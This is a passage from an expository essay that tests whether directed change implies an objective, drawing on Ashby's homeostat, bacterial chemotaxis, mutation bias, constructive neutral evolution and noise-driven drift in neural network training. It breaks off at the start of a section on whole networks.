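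But no part of the homeostat compares one setting with another. A relay responds only to whether an angle is past the limit, so the machine keeps a setting that barely holds the magnets just as it keeps one that holds them firmly. It has no record of the settings it has discarded. An observer can predict that it will become stable, but usually not which combination it will end up with. Once stable, it stops changing unless something disturbs it.

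This kind of search can also be extremely slow. If each of n parts has an even chance of being right on any trial, and the search stops only when all of them are right at once, the average number of trials is 2ⁿ. That is 16 trials for four parts, but about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Ashby accepted that ultrastability alone was inadequate for large systems in which everything affects everything else. Later chapters of the book consider systems in which many variables stay constant for long stretches, so that the parts can adapt more or less separately.

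### Who chose 45 degrees?

The relay is inside the homeostat, but Ashby set its limit. This looks like a problem for step 3, which requires the criterion to be internal to the system that changes.

Ashby discussed this division of labour in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates out the stones. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them makes a choice worth one bit of information. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number in a directory of 50,000 makes a choice worth log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. In the homeostat, Ashby chose the condition for the machine to come to rest, and the machine found a combination that met it. He had not foreseen which combinations would work, so in this sense the machine selected more than he did.

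An engineer also supplied the ratchet walker's catch, but the walker passed the intervention test only together with that engineer. The homeostat passes alone, because its switches would still have found a new setting if Ashby had left the room before someone reversed the wire. The homeostat therefore has an objective, even though someone else supplied it.

If only self-chosen limits counted, no animal would qualify either. The kitten did not choose the skin temperature at which it backs away from a fire. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956; excerpted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 1*, 2019), Ashby attributes such features to two billion years in which forms that could not survive disappeared. If natural selection can give a kitten an objective, it is hard to see why an engineer cannot give one to a machine.

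Step 3 has a more serious difficulty, which is where to draw the boundary of the system. If an observer counts only the four magnets, the system changes its way of behaving, but the criterion lies outside it, in the relays and switches. If the observer adds the four switch positions, the system has eight variables and contains the criterion, but it always follows one fixed rule and never reorganises. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, summarises a later paper in which Ashby made the same point about every supposedly self-organising system. He argued that if the rule that turns present states into future states seems to depend on the present state, the true rule is a different one, which has not changed.

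A defender of step 3 can accept this, because the eight-variable system still changes its state in a predictable direction, which is all the four-step argument requires. But the homeostat satisfies the step only because someone has drawn the system's boundary widely enough to include all eight variables.

### How a bacterium climbs without steering

*E. coli* lives in the human gut and is about a thousandth of a millimetre across. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, by the biophysicist Howard Berg (1988), reviews how it moves towards chemicals that attract it. The cell has about six thin filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along at about 20 micrometres (μm) a second. This movement, called a run, lasts about one second on average. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate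 and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new direction, more or less at random.

The cell cannot steer, and collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90° within ten seconds. To tell whether it is heading in the right direction, it compares the present with the recent past. Comparing its front with its back would not work. A swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind because it is moving, so every direction would seem right.

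Researchers worked out the comparison by fixing cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and giving them very short pulses of an attractant called aspartate. For about a second after a pulse, the motor spent more of its time turning in the direction that produces runs. For the next three seconds it spent less time than usual doing so, and the two effects were equal in size. Berg explains that this response is enough to predict how the cell reacts to any small change in concentration. The last second counts positively, and the three seconds before it count negatively. A rough version is:

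signal = average concentration over the last second − average over the three seconds before.

If the concentration is constant, the signal is zero, however high the concentration. If it rises by r every second, the signal is 2r, because the midpoints of the two periods are two seconds apart.

The comparison needs a fast process and a slow one. When an attractant binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, tumbles quickly become less likely. Enzymes then attach methyl groups to the receptor, which gradually cancels the effect. The amount of methylation therefore serves as a record of the concentration a few seconds ago. In mutants without the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups, the negative part of the response was missing. The system is so sensitive that, with about 600 receptors for aspartate, one more occupied receptor raises the share of time the motor spends in the running direction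 by about a tenth.

A positive signal tends to lengthen the cell's current run, while a moderately negative one leaves the run at its ordinary length. Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist" for this reason.

To calculate the resulting drift in one dimension, suppose that runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average, runs down it last 1.0 second, and a tumble of 0.1 seconds follows each run. Each tumble is equally likely to point the bacterium up or down the gradient, so half the runs go each way.

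- An upward run gains 1.5 × 20 = 30 μm and takes 1.6 seconds, including the tumble.
- A downward run loses 1.0 × 20 = 20 μm and takes 1.1 seconds.

One of each gives a net gain of 10 μm in 2.7 seconds, or about 3.7 μm a second. That is about 13 millimetres an hour, even though each of the cell's new directions is random.

In three dimensions most runs go partly sideways, so a run in a random upward direction gains on average half its length in height. This cuts the drift to about 1.9 μm a second. Berg reports a fuller simulation of 100 cells for ten minutes each, in which run length depended on the signal and the water kept knocking the cells off course. The mean drift was 1.7 μm a second, about 8% of the swimming speed. In the one track Berg shows, most of the progress came from two long runs out of 35.

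If an experimenter moves the attractant to the other side, the drift reverses, so the bacterium passes the intervention test much as the sensor-guided walker does. But a 1974 experiment by Brown and Berg shows how limited its objective is. They used an enzyme to produce attractant throughout the liquid, so the concentration rose everywhere at once. All the cells' runs became longer, whichever way the cells were swimming. Kenton and colleagues would treat this as a warning sign, because a system with a real objective should stop responding once its choices make no difference. The cell cannot tell whether its own swimming caused the improvement. The sensor-guided walker would make the same mistake if the whole hill rose beneath it, and would keep every step.

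A bacterium steers by whether certain receptors are filling up, so the objective also isn't food as such. The cells in the pulse experiments responded to aspartate and to α-methylaspartate, a close relative that they cannot digest, and a bacterium will climb a gradient of either one. In the gut, the filling of these receptors is usually a good guide to where the food is.

### Powers and random reorganisation

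William Powers founded perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive at certain levels. He thought the bacterium's method could explain how a nervous system first becomes organised. A newborn baby needs a way to do this that does not depend on skills it has yet to acquire. Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, recalls the answer he first published in 1960. The body monitors critical variables, for which the genes set reference levels. If one of them departs from its level, connections in the brain change at random until the resulting behaviour happens to bring the variable back. The organisation at that moment then stays in place.

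This differs from the theory of reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens whatever behaviour produced it. Powers argues that reinforcement cannot easily explain why water does not reward an animal that is hungry but not thirsty. On his account, water does not reduce the error that hunger causes, so the changes continue.

Random rewiring seems hopelessly inefficient, as the homeostat's 2ⁿ trials suggest. But a bacterium does not have to wait for complete success. It gets a signal on every run about whether things are improving, and Powers proposed that reorganisation uses a similar signal. If a random change makes the error grow, another change follows at once. If the error is shrinking, the next change comes later. (Powers writes that *E. coli* tumbles sooner when it is heading down the gradient. Berg's account is that downward runs merely fail to get longer, but a difference in timing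 produces the drift in either case.)

This method is much faster than a search that responds only to complete success. In a space with n dimensions, a random direction leads uphill half the time, whatever n is, but the progress per run shrinks as n grows. On average, an uphill run gains about 64% of its length in two dimensions, 50% in three and 11% in fifty. The time needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of n, whereas the time for a search that responds only to complete success doubles with each extra part. Powers used the method to solve sets of simultaneous equations and found it respectably fast with as many as 50 variables, though he did not know its practical limits.

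He also wrote a computer program that lets a person play the bacterium. A spot moves across the screen, and the only control is the space bar, which sends the spot off in a new random direction. People quickly learn to tap again when the spot is moving away from a target circle and to wait when it is approaching. Powers says they always get there, on average at least half as fast as if they could steer. Richard Marken and Powers turned this task into a psychological experiment in *Random-Walk Chemotaxis* (1989). People reliably brought the spot to the target by timing their presses, although each press had an unpredictable effect. Reward could not have taught them to make the presses that led in the right direction, because those presses were no different from the others.

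The task separates the method from its objective. Someone who has to keep the spot out of the circle can use the same key, waiting when the spot moves away and tapping when it approaches. The random changes are the same in both versions, so the direction must come from the person's rule for ending them.

Ashby quotes a natural example from the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who studied *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube and draws in food with a current of water. When Jennings added a cloud of carmine grains to the water, the animal at first carried on as normal, then bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed its current, and if that failed too, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the grains again, it contracted immediately instead of repeating the whole series. Eventually it broke its attachment and swam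 away. *Stentor* keeps changing its behaviour until the irritation ends. It tries its responses in a fairly regular order, so this method doesn't require randomness.

### Does anything matter to the bacterium?

All of these systems have at least a minimal objective. Step 4 would be more interesting if a stopping rule also gave a system an interest, so that things could go well or badly for it.

We cannot learn this from the older systems account of goals, which is based on plasticity and persistence. The homeostat and the bacterium have both properties, but so does a marble in a bowl. Nagel tried to exclude the marble by also requiring that the system's own structure bring about the balance between the forces that disturb it and those that restore it. An engine's speed governor qualifies, because its arms stop tracking the engine's speed when someone disconnects it. The homeostat would also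 qualify, because disconnecting its relays ends its ability to recover. Bedau replies that the marble qualifies too, because it stops returning to the centre if someone smashes the bowl. He does not think that complexity helps either, because his rubber-band pendulum is still just a pendulum even if the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature.

Bedau proposes that goal-directed behaviour must be good for something or someone. He imagines an animal with a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The marble rolls exactly as it would outside the animal, but keeping it at the bottom now helps the animal stay upright, so the organ is part of a system with a goal. On this view, the homeostat on Ashby's workbench has a goal only as part of a larger system that includes Ashby, for whom the demonstration was useful. If it flew a plane, it would serve the goals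 of the people on board. Nothing goes well or badly for the homeostat itself in either case. A bacterium that swims towards food is presumably more like Bedau's example of a plant, for which water is good whether or not anyone wants the plant to live.

Bedau contrasts the plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath. The whirlpool also needs a supply of water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it, because it has no interests to promote. His account covers what follows from having interests, but he acknowledges that explaining why the plant has them and the whirlpool doesn't would take a theory of value, which he does not provide.

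The organisational account tries to fill this gap. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* traces it to Immanuel Kant's description of a natural purpose as an "organised and self-organising being". Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that a living system determines itself, in that the effects of its activity help determine the conditions under which it can exist. Norms come from this dependence. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a heart, whose function is to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, lungs and rest of the body rely on it to maintain themselves, and the heart relies on them.

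This clearly distinguishes the cell from the machine. *E. coli* has to keep taking in energy and material to rebuild itself, including the receptors and enzymes it uses to find food. If it fails for long enough, it falls apart and can no longer regulate anything. The homeostat does not fall apart if a magnet stays far past its limit for a week while the switches keep stepping. Its power comes from the mains, and finding a stable setting does not repair a worn relay. Its owner can also unplug it and store it without harming it.

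The difference explains why the bacterium's limits might matter to it when the 45° limit does not matter to the homeostat, even though neither set its own limits. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all hold a stable pattern, but a user or designer gives the thermostat its purpose, whereas the cell's parts help maintain the organisation they depend on.

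The candle flame is still awkward for this account, since its activity also helps to maintain the conditions for its existence. Mossio and Bich answer that the system must also produce the constraints that shape its own activity. A cell does this when it makes its membrane, but a flame does not make its wick. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, doubts that accounts of this family succeed. In autocatalysis, the products of a chemical reaction speed up the reaction that makes them. He argues that such processes can have the defining features of autopoiesis, the self-production on which the organisational account draws, without having any purpose. He also argues that appealing to closed circles of constraints or to autonomy does not explain where the norms come from.

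If García-Valdecasas is right, nobody has yet explained in these terms why a bacterium has interests. But that doesn't support the four-step argument, because the bacterium's direction comes from comparing the present with the recent past, not from an interest, and the comparison works whether or not anything depends on the result. The cells in Berg's simulation drift up the gradient without eating, growing or dying. A mutant without working filaments has as much at stake in finding food as its relatives do, but it goes nowhere.

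So even the argument's best cases don't support the word "interest" in step 4. They support "preference" slightly better, since the bacterium's runs express a ranking of rising concentrations above steady or falling ones, and the homeostat's relays separate outcomes within the limit from those beyond it. Only "objective" holds up in these cases, and the remaining question is whether it holds for every internal criterion.

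### Digits that turn into zeros

Ashby (1962) unintentionally gave a counterexample in *Principles of the self-organizing system*. A computer starts with its memory full of random digits from 0 to 9. It repeatedly takes two of them, multiplies them, and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. If it draws 7 and 8, the product is 56, so a 6 replaces the 7.

The product of two numbers is odd only if both are odd, so an odd digit can become even but an even digit can never become odd. Zero has an advantage over the other even digits because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Ashby describes this in terms of natural selection, with the even digits driving out the odd ones and the zeros then driving out the other even digits.

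The speed of this process is easy to calculate for a very large store if every digit takes one turn per round with a partner drawn at random. A digit is odd after a round only if both it and its partner were odd, so the share of odd digits is squared each round. The same is true of the share of digits not divisible by 5, which starts at 80%. The zeros are the digits divisible by both 2 and 5.

| Rounds | Even digits, including zeros | Zeros |
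|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 27% |
| 2 | 94% | 55% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 83% |
| 4 | 99.998% | 97% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

This is directed change. The pairings supply the variation, and multiplication determines which digits last and which disappear. The criterion lies in the machine's own rule of operation, so the example satisfies the first three steps about as well as the homeostat does. But the store has no objective. Suppose an experimenter changes the rule from multiplication to addition after the second round. The zeros, which by then make up 55% of the store, fall back towards 10%, and nothing in the store counteracts the fall. When Ashby reversed a wire in the homeostat, by contrast, the switches moved until they reached another setting that kept the magnets centred.

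A defender could reply that the store's objective is whatever state it comes to rest in, but then cooling coffee would have an objective too. The claim in Ashby's paper that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web) seems to support the reply. But if every machine that settles down is selecting, then selection is far too common to be a sign of an objective.

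Ashby explained that the homeostat, too, selects by going to equilibrium. But it also has relays that respond when the magnets move outside their limits and keep changing the wiring until the magnets return. The store of digits has no part that responds to a shortage of zeros.

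## Evolution without selection: biased mutation, ratchets and boundaries

Step 1 of the argument claims that change cannot have a direction unless something keeps some variations and drops others. Ashby's store of digits meets that condition, though it has no objective. Some evolutionary trends have causes other than natural selection, even though evolution looks like the best evidence for step 1, since mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs and selection keeps the useful ones. Biologists have an equation that separates selection from these other causes.

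### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory late in his career, published the equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it for a population of parents and their offspring:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

- z is the value of some trait in a parent, such as its height.
- Δz is the average difference between a parent's offspring and the parent itself.
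- w is the parent's relative fitness, meaning its share of the next generation divided by its share of this one. Its average over all parents is 1.
- E is the average over all parents, so ΔE(z) is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, E(wz) − E(w)E(z). It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

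A parent with trait value z has offspring with the value z + Δz, which together count w times as much as the parent did, so the offspring's average is E(wz) + E(wΔz). Because E(w) = 1, subtracting the parents' average, E(z), gives the Price equation, in which the change in the average is Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Suppose half the parents are type A (z = 0) and half are type B (z = 1), offspring always match their parents, and w is 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so selection alone raises B's share from 50% to 55%.

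Now suppose that A and B are equally fit, so w is 1 for everyone and the covariance is zero. Copying is imperfect, however. Out of every 1,000 offspring of A parents, 3 are B, and out of every 1,000 offspring of B parents, 1 is A. If p is B's share of the population, the transmission term is

0.003 × (1 − p) − 0.001 × p = 0.003 − 0.004p.

A population that starts as all A is 37.5% B after about 173 generations and 74% B after 1,000. It settles at 75% B, where mutations from A to B balance those from B to A. Selection does not favour B, but anyone who knows the two mutation rates can predict which way the population will move.

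A line of descent stays B for 1,000 generations on average and A for only 333, so a defender of step 1 might answer that something does make B last. But a trend can occur without this difference. Suppose a useless stretch of DNA gains a letter with probability 3 in 1,000 each generation and loses one with probability 1 in 1,000. As long as it has letters to lose, it keeps any given length for 250 generations on average, so no length lasts longer than another. The stretch still grows by about two letters every 1,000 generations, for the same reason that the walker with the loaded coin moves forward.

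For step 1, the equation shows that directed change without selection is possible. It cannot show that such change happens in nature, because it follows from definitions. Gardner stresses that it makes no prediction and does not assume that either term is larger. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, and Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to be told. Experiments are needed to find out how often directed change occurs without selection.

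### Mutation bias

R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, who helped found the mathematical theory of evolution, argued around 1930 that biased mutation hardly matters. If B left 10% fewer offspring than A, selection would hold B at about 0.003/0.1, or 3% of the population, instead of 75%. Real mutations are usually much rarer. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, even a 1% disadvantage would keep B at about 0.1%. Fisher concluded that biologists should set aside every theory in which mutation directs evolution.

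This calculation treats mutation only as a pressure on the shares of existing variants. *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (Lev Yampolsky and Stoltzfus, 2001) studies what happens when evolution has to wait for new variants to appear. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) explains their model with a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches out until it finds a hold, and is more likely to move to that hold if it is higher up. If the robot's left limbs are longer, it will find more holds on the left, so it will climb to the left as well as upwards.

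In the model, a population can evolve in either of two ways. The "right" mutation gives a 2% advantage and the "left" mutation only 1%, but the left one arises B times as often. (B is now a number, not a type.) Most new mutations die out by chance while they are still rare, even if they are beneficial. One with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of taking over. The odds that the population goes left are therefore

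B × (2 × 0.01)/(2 × 0.02) = B/2.

If B is 16, the population evolves the inferior change eight times as often as the better one. Simulations of populations of 100 and 1,000 agreed with the formula. The odds stayed the same when Stoltzfus varied the strength of selection 200-fold. If mutation and selection were opposing forces, as Fisher and Haldane supposed, stronger selection should have made the better change evolve more often.

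The effect depends on the supply of variants. When both variants were already present at 0.5% of the population, the fitter one nearly always won and the mutation bias made essentially no difference. Stoltzfus compares this situation to a buffet, where someone who prefers tuna will choose it. He compares waiting for new mutations to a sushi conveyor, where the same person may eat more salmon if five plates of salmon pass for each plate of tuna.

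*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on real organisms. In the clearest one, Horton and colleagues studied two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to swim. One strain regained it through the same single-letter mutation more than 95% of the time, while the other used mutations in many different genes. The researchers suspected that this was due to nearby differences in the DNA that had no effect on the protein. When they removed these differences from the first strain, it stopped relying on that mutation, and when they added them to the second strain, it began to rely on it.

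Ordinary mutation biases also influence adaptation. Each DNA letter can change into three others, one by a transition and two by transversions. If all three changes were equally likely, a third of mutations would be transitions, but in most species the share is higher. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collected cases in which separate lineages had evolved the same useful change, such as resistance to an insecticide or blood suited to high altitude. Of 231 such changes in nature, 132 were transitions, compared with the 77 expected without a bias. Measurements of fitness show hardly any difference between transitions and transversions among the most beneficial mutations, so the excess is probably not due to transitions being more useful.

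The most common outcome is often not the fittest one available. When Rokyta and colleagues let 20 populations of a virus adapt, the most common first step in adaptation ranked fourth in fitness. Mutation bias has less effect as the supply of mutations grows. In simulations that Cano and colleagues describe, most of this decline occurs as the number of relevant new mutations rises from one every hundred generations to one per generation.

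Selection is still at work in all these experiments, and without it the robot would not climb. The experiments therefore don't refute step 1 on their own, but they show that keeping and dropping may explain only part of a direction. Stoltzfus writes in *Constructive neutral evolution* (2012) that evolution introduces variants and then sorts them, and that either process can be non-random. How much a bias in the variants introduced matters over many steps depends on the terrain. On a smooth mountain with one summit, longer left limbs change only the robot's route to the top. On a rugged one, they also affect which peak it ends up on. In a simulation of a protein on rugged terrain, a modest bias towards the DNA letters G and C steadily changed the protein's composition, although every accepted step was an improvement.

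A defender could reply that earlier selection produced the bias, much as Bickhard and Campbell trace guidance back to either luck or selection. The enzymes that copy and repair DNA evolved, and they influence which mutations are common. *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022) reports that mutations in a small plant are rarer where they would do more harm, though other researchers dispute this. But selection for accurate copying would not explain why one strain of *Pseudomonas* regains swimming through a mutation at one particular letter of one gene. Horton and colleagues also created the bias themselves, and it worked just as well without an evolutionary history.

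### Ratchets in the cell

Mutation bias has a larger effect when something blocks the way back. In 1999 Stoltzfus proposed a process of this kind, constructive neutral evolution, to explain why some parts of cells are far more complicated than their jobs seem to require. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, describe how it works:

1. A cell has some spare capacity, such as a second copy of a gene.
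2. Because of the spare, a mutation that would once have been harmful does no damage.
3. The mutation spreads through the population by chance.
4. The cell now needs what used to be spare, so selection removes descendants that lose it.

Step 3 is far more likely to add such a dependence than to remove one, because there are many ways to damage a gene and few ways to repair it exactly. So the cell accumulates parts it cannot do without, even though it was no worse off before it had them.

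The best evidence comes from a pump called the V-ATPase, which makes compartments inside cells acidic. In animals, the pump has a ring of proteins made up of one copy of Vma16 and several of Vma3. In fungi, the ring also includes a third protein, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing. That the pump needs Vma11 doesn't show that Vma11 does something new.

Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), tested this by rebuilding the ancient proteins. They inferred the ancestral sequences from those of 139 modern relatives, made the corresponding genes and put them into yeast that lacked its own versions. Two ancestral proteins were enough to replace all three modern ones. The yeast grew again in conditions that require a working pump, and its compartments became acidic.

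Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated at least 800 million years ago. The original protein could fit on either side of Vma16 in the ring. After the duplication, one copy lost the ability to fit on one side, and the other lost a fit that it needed elsewhere in the ring, so a complete ring needed both. The researchers reproduced much of this by making single changes to the ancestral protein. One historical mutation left it unable to do Vma3's job, and another greatly reduced its ability to do Vma11's. They could not rule out that the specialised proteins brought some benefit, but found no evidence of a new function. The same thing may have happened repeatedly, as *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) reports at least eight other duplications that resemble this one.

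This process includes keeping and dropping, because a fungus that loses Vma11 has a broken pump and selection removes it. But the criterion is that the pump works, and both the old ring and the new one meet it. To predict that the ring would gain a part, someone who knew this criterion would also need to know that mutations destroy fits between proteins more often than they create them. No criterion here favors a more complicated pump, though an observer could describe the fungi as if they were trying to make one.

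A second ratchet may affect far more proteins. Many proteins work in pairs, and biologists usually assume that pairing is useful. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) reports that a team led by Joseph Thornton and Georg Hochberg rebuilt the ancestors of the proteins that respond to steroid hormones. The ancient proteins worked equally well alone and in pairs, but pairing has lasted for 450 million years.

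Mutations often introduce amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that repel water. On the exposed surface of a single protein, these amino acids interfere with folding, so selection removes the mutations. Where two proteins touch, water doesn't reach the surface, and such mutations can accumulate harmlessly. Once enough have accumulated, separating the two proteins would expose the water-repelling amino acids and damage both. The team found signs of this in most of the hundreds of paired proteins they examined.

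It is harder to determine how many of the pairs are useless. Abrusán and Foguet (2023), in *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, looked at pairs of identical proteins. They estimated that pairing probably contributes nothing to the protein's biochemical function in about 35%, and perhaps as many as 42%, of pairs where each partner binds its target molecules separately and the contact area is not large. Pairing is usually useful where the two partners form the binding site together. They also found that selection maintains most contact surfaces. This doesn't show that the pairing is useful, because selection would also preserve a useless pair if separating it did harm.

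Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that most proposed cases of constructive neutral evolution are still speculative and that the theory lacks a mathematical form. A change that begins neutrally can also become adaptive. The ancestors of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, first formed pairs, possibly without any benefit, but the later step from pairs to groups of four immediately improved how the protein worked.

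### A wall on one side

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that complexity could have risen over the history of life without a bias or a ratchet. He compared this to a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall, who tends to end up further from the wall because he cannot go through it. Life presumably began close to the simplest form that can exist. If lineages then became simpler or more complex with equal probability, average complexity would still rise, as the average position does for the fair-coin walker with a floor at zero.

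Some boundaries involve selection. If some organisms are too simple to survive, selection removes them, though it does not favor any of the survivors over the others. Other boundaries need no selection because no mutation can cross them. For example, an animal cannot have fewer than zero spare copies of a gene.

Gould also warned against looking only at the most complex species. Suppose 1,000 walkers start at zero, with no floor, and each steps forward or back on the toss of a fair coin. Their average position stays close to zero, but the leader will be about 32 steps ahead after 100 tosses and about 65 ahead after 400. An observer who recorded only the leader would see steady progress, even though no walker is more likely to step forward than back.

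Daniel McShea, a biologist who studies complexity, distinguished passive trends, which spread out from a boundary, from driven trends, in which lineages themselves tend to change in one direction. Three tests can help to tell them apart:

- **The minimum.** In a driven trend, the simplest members of the group should become more complex too. In a passive trend, some usually stay near the wall.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** In a driven trend, increases should outnumber decreases, even far from the wall.
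- **Subgroups.** A branch that starts far from the wall should spread evenly in a passive trend. If it has a long tail on the complex side, like the whole group, the trend is probably driven.

The overall distribution cannot show whether a trend is driven. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020), a study of 91 bacterial genomes, found a long tail of high values for most of its measures, but this fits both explanations, so the researchers needed the other tests to argue that the trend was driven. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019), a study of the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, rejected both a random walk and a long-term driven trend. In the best model, complexity shifted several times, each time to a new level around which it then varied.

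A driven trend need not involve selection either. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) notes that McShea's category of driven trends includes cases where new species tend to differ from their ancestors in one direction, but excludes cases where some species survive or multiply better than others. A bias in mutation could produce the first kind of case. So a passive trend resembles the walker with the floor and a driven trend resembles the one with the loaded coin, but we can't infer what caused a trend from which walker it resembles.

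McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later proposed a more general principle, the zero-force evolutionary law. According to this law, diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever selection and other constraints are absent. By complexity they mean the number of kinds of parts or how much the parts differ, whatever the parts do. For example, suppose two neighbouring bones start out the same length, and each grows or shrinks by one unit at random in every generation. Neither bone tends to grow or shrink overall, but the average difference between them after t generations is about √(4t/π), which is 11 units after 100 generations and 23 after 400. This increase also depends on a boundary, because two bones cannot differ by less than zero.

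It is less clear how often the law explains anything in nature. *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* (2019) treats it as a baseline for comparison and notes that McShea and Brandon themselves accept that organisms are rarely, if ever, free of selection and constraint. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) finds no consensus on whether this law, constructive neutral evolution or selection best explains the growth of complexity, and suggests that each may operate at a different scale. But Step 1 is the claim that direction always requires selection, so it fails even if the other mechanisms account for only some of the growth.

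### Directed, but not towards what works

A defender could accept all of this and narrow the claim. If "directed" means "towards what works", step 1 means only that a system will not regularly get better at something unless something keeps the better variations and drops the worse ones. None of these examples contradicts that, because the fungal pump gained a part without working any better, and two bones can become different lengths without helping the animal walk. The narrower claim is also closer to what Bickhard and Campbell defended, since they argued about fit rather than direction.

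The narrower claim is probably true, but it makes the argument much weaker. The four steps were supposed to infer a hidden criterion from a change that anyone could observe. "What works" already contains a criterion, so step 2 now adds very little. Someone who notices a trend must first show that it is an improvement, which can be hard. For example, Vma11 is essential to every yeast cell that has it, and showing that the pump once worked without it required reconstructing proteins from hundreds of millions of years ago.

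The conclusion also weakens, from the claim that a system without an objective, preference or interest can only fluctuate to the claim that it will not reliably improve. Such a system could still drift a long way in a predictable direction. The builders of a goal-free AI therefore could not infer from its lack of goals that it would stay as they made it, and if it drifted, they could not conclude that they had overlooked a goal.

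Even when a change is an improvement, selection may not explain why that improvement occurred rather than another. Cano and colleagues give an example from colorectal cancer. Selection favours tumour cells that resist the drug cetuximab, and several mutations in a gene called KRAS can make them resistant. One of these, Q61H, is common in resistant tumours because chemotherapy makes the type of DNA change that produces it more frequent, even though other mutations give the cancer cells a larger advantage.

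## A neural network that keeps changing after its error reaches zero

Mutation bias can give evolution a direction because some variants arise more often than others. Neural network training is a stranger case, because random disturbances push the system in one direction even though they have no bias.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Its loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, called labels. Gradient descent calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

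A large network often has far more parameters than training examples, so many different parameter settings fit the data perfectly. With fixed labels, training stops at the first of these settings it reaches, because the loss and its gradient are both zero there. But if someone adds a fresh random error to each label every time training uses it, the network keeps moving in a predictable direction among the settings that fit the true labels, even though the errors average zero.

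### Two numbers that multiply to 1

A model with only two parameters, a and b, can produce the effect. Its output is the product ab, and the correct output is 1. Every point on the curve ab = 1 gives zero error, including a = b = 1 and a = 4, b = 0.25.

Let r be the output minus the label, and let the loss be r²/2. The gradient is then rb for a and ra for b. With a learning rate of h, one step of SGD makes these changes:

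- a becomes a − hrb
- b becomes b − hra

Adding and subtracting the two lines gives:

- a + b becomes (a + b)(1 − hr)
- a − b becomes (a − b)(1 + hr)

Multiplying these together shows what happens to a² − b², which measures how unbalanced the parameters are:

a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − h²r²).

Since r is squared, its sign makes no difference. A share price that rises by 1% and falls by 1% ends up 0.01% lower, whichever change comes first. In the same way, every step shrinks the imbalance a little, provided r isn't zero and the steps are small.

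Without noise, r is zero at a = 4, b = 0.25, so a model that starts there never moves. Now add +1 or −1 to the label at random before each step. The product ab fluctuates around 1, and r² averages slightly more than 1. With h = 0.01, each step shrinks the imbalance by about one part in 10,000, so it halves in 6,000 to 7,000 steps. Leaving out the fluctuations, the model moves along the curve like this:

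| Steps (approximate) | a | b | a² − b² | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| 6,500 | 2.84 | 0.35 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 13,000 | 2.05 | 0.49 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 27,000 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 41,000 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The imbalance never grows, so the model resembles the ratchet walker. But the ratchet blocks backward steps, while SGD carries out every step in full, and each one happens to reduce the imbalance.

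Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained nearly the same model in *Learning the identity*, but theirs also multiplies ab by a random input. In each of their four runs, a and b moved quickly onto the curve and then drifted slowly along it, ending at either a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

### From two parameters to a whole network

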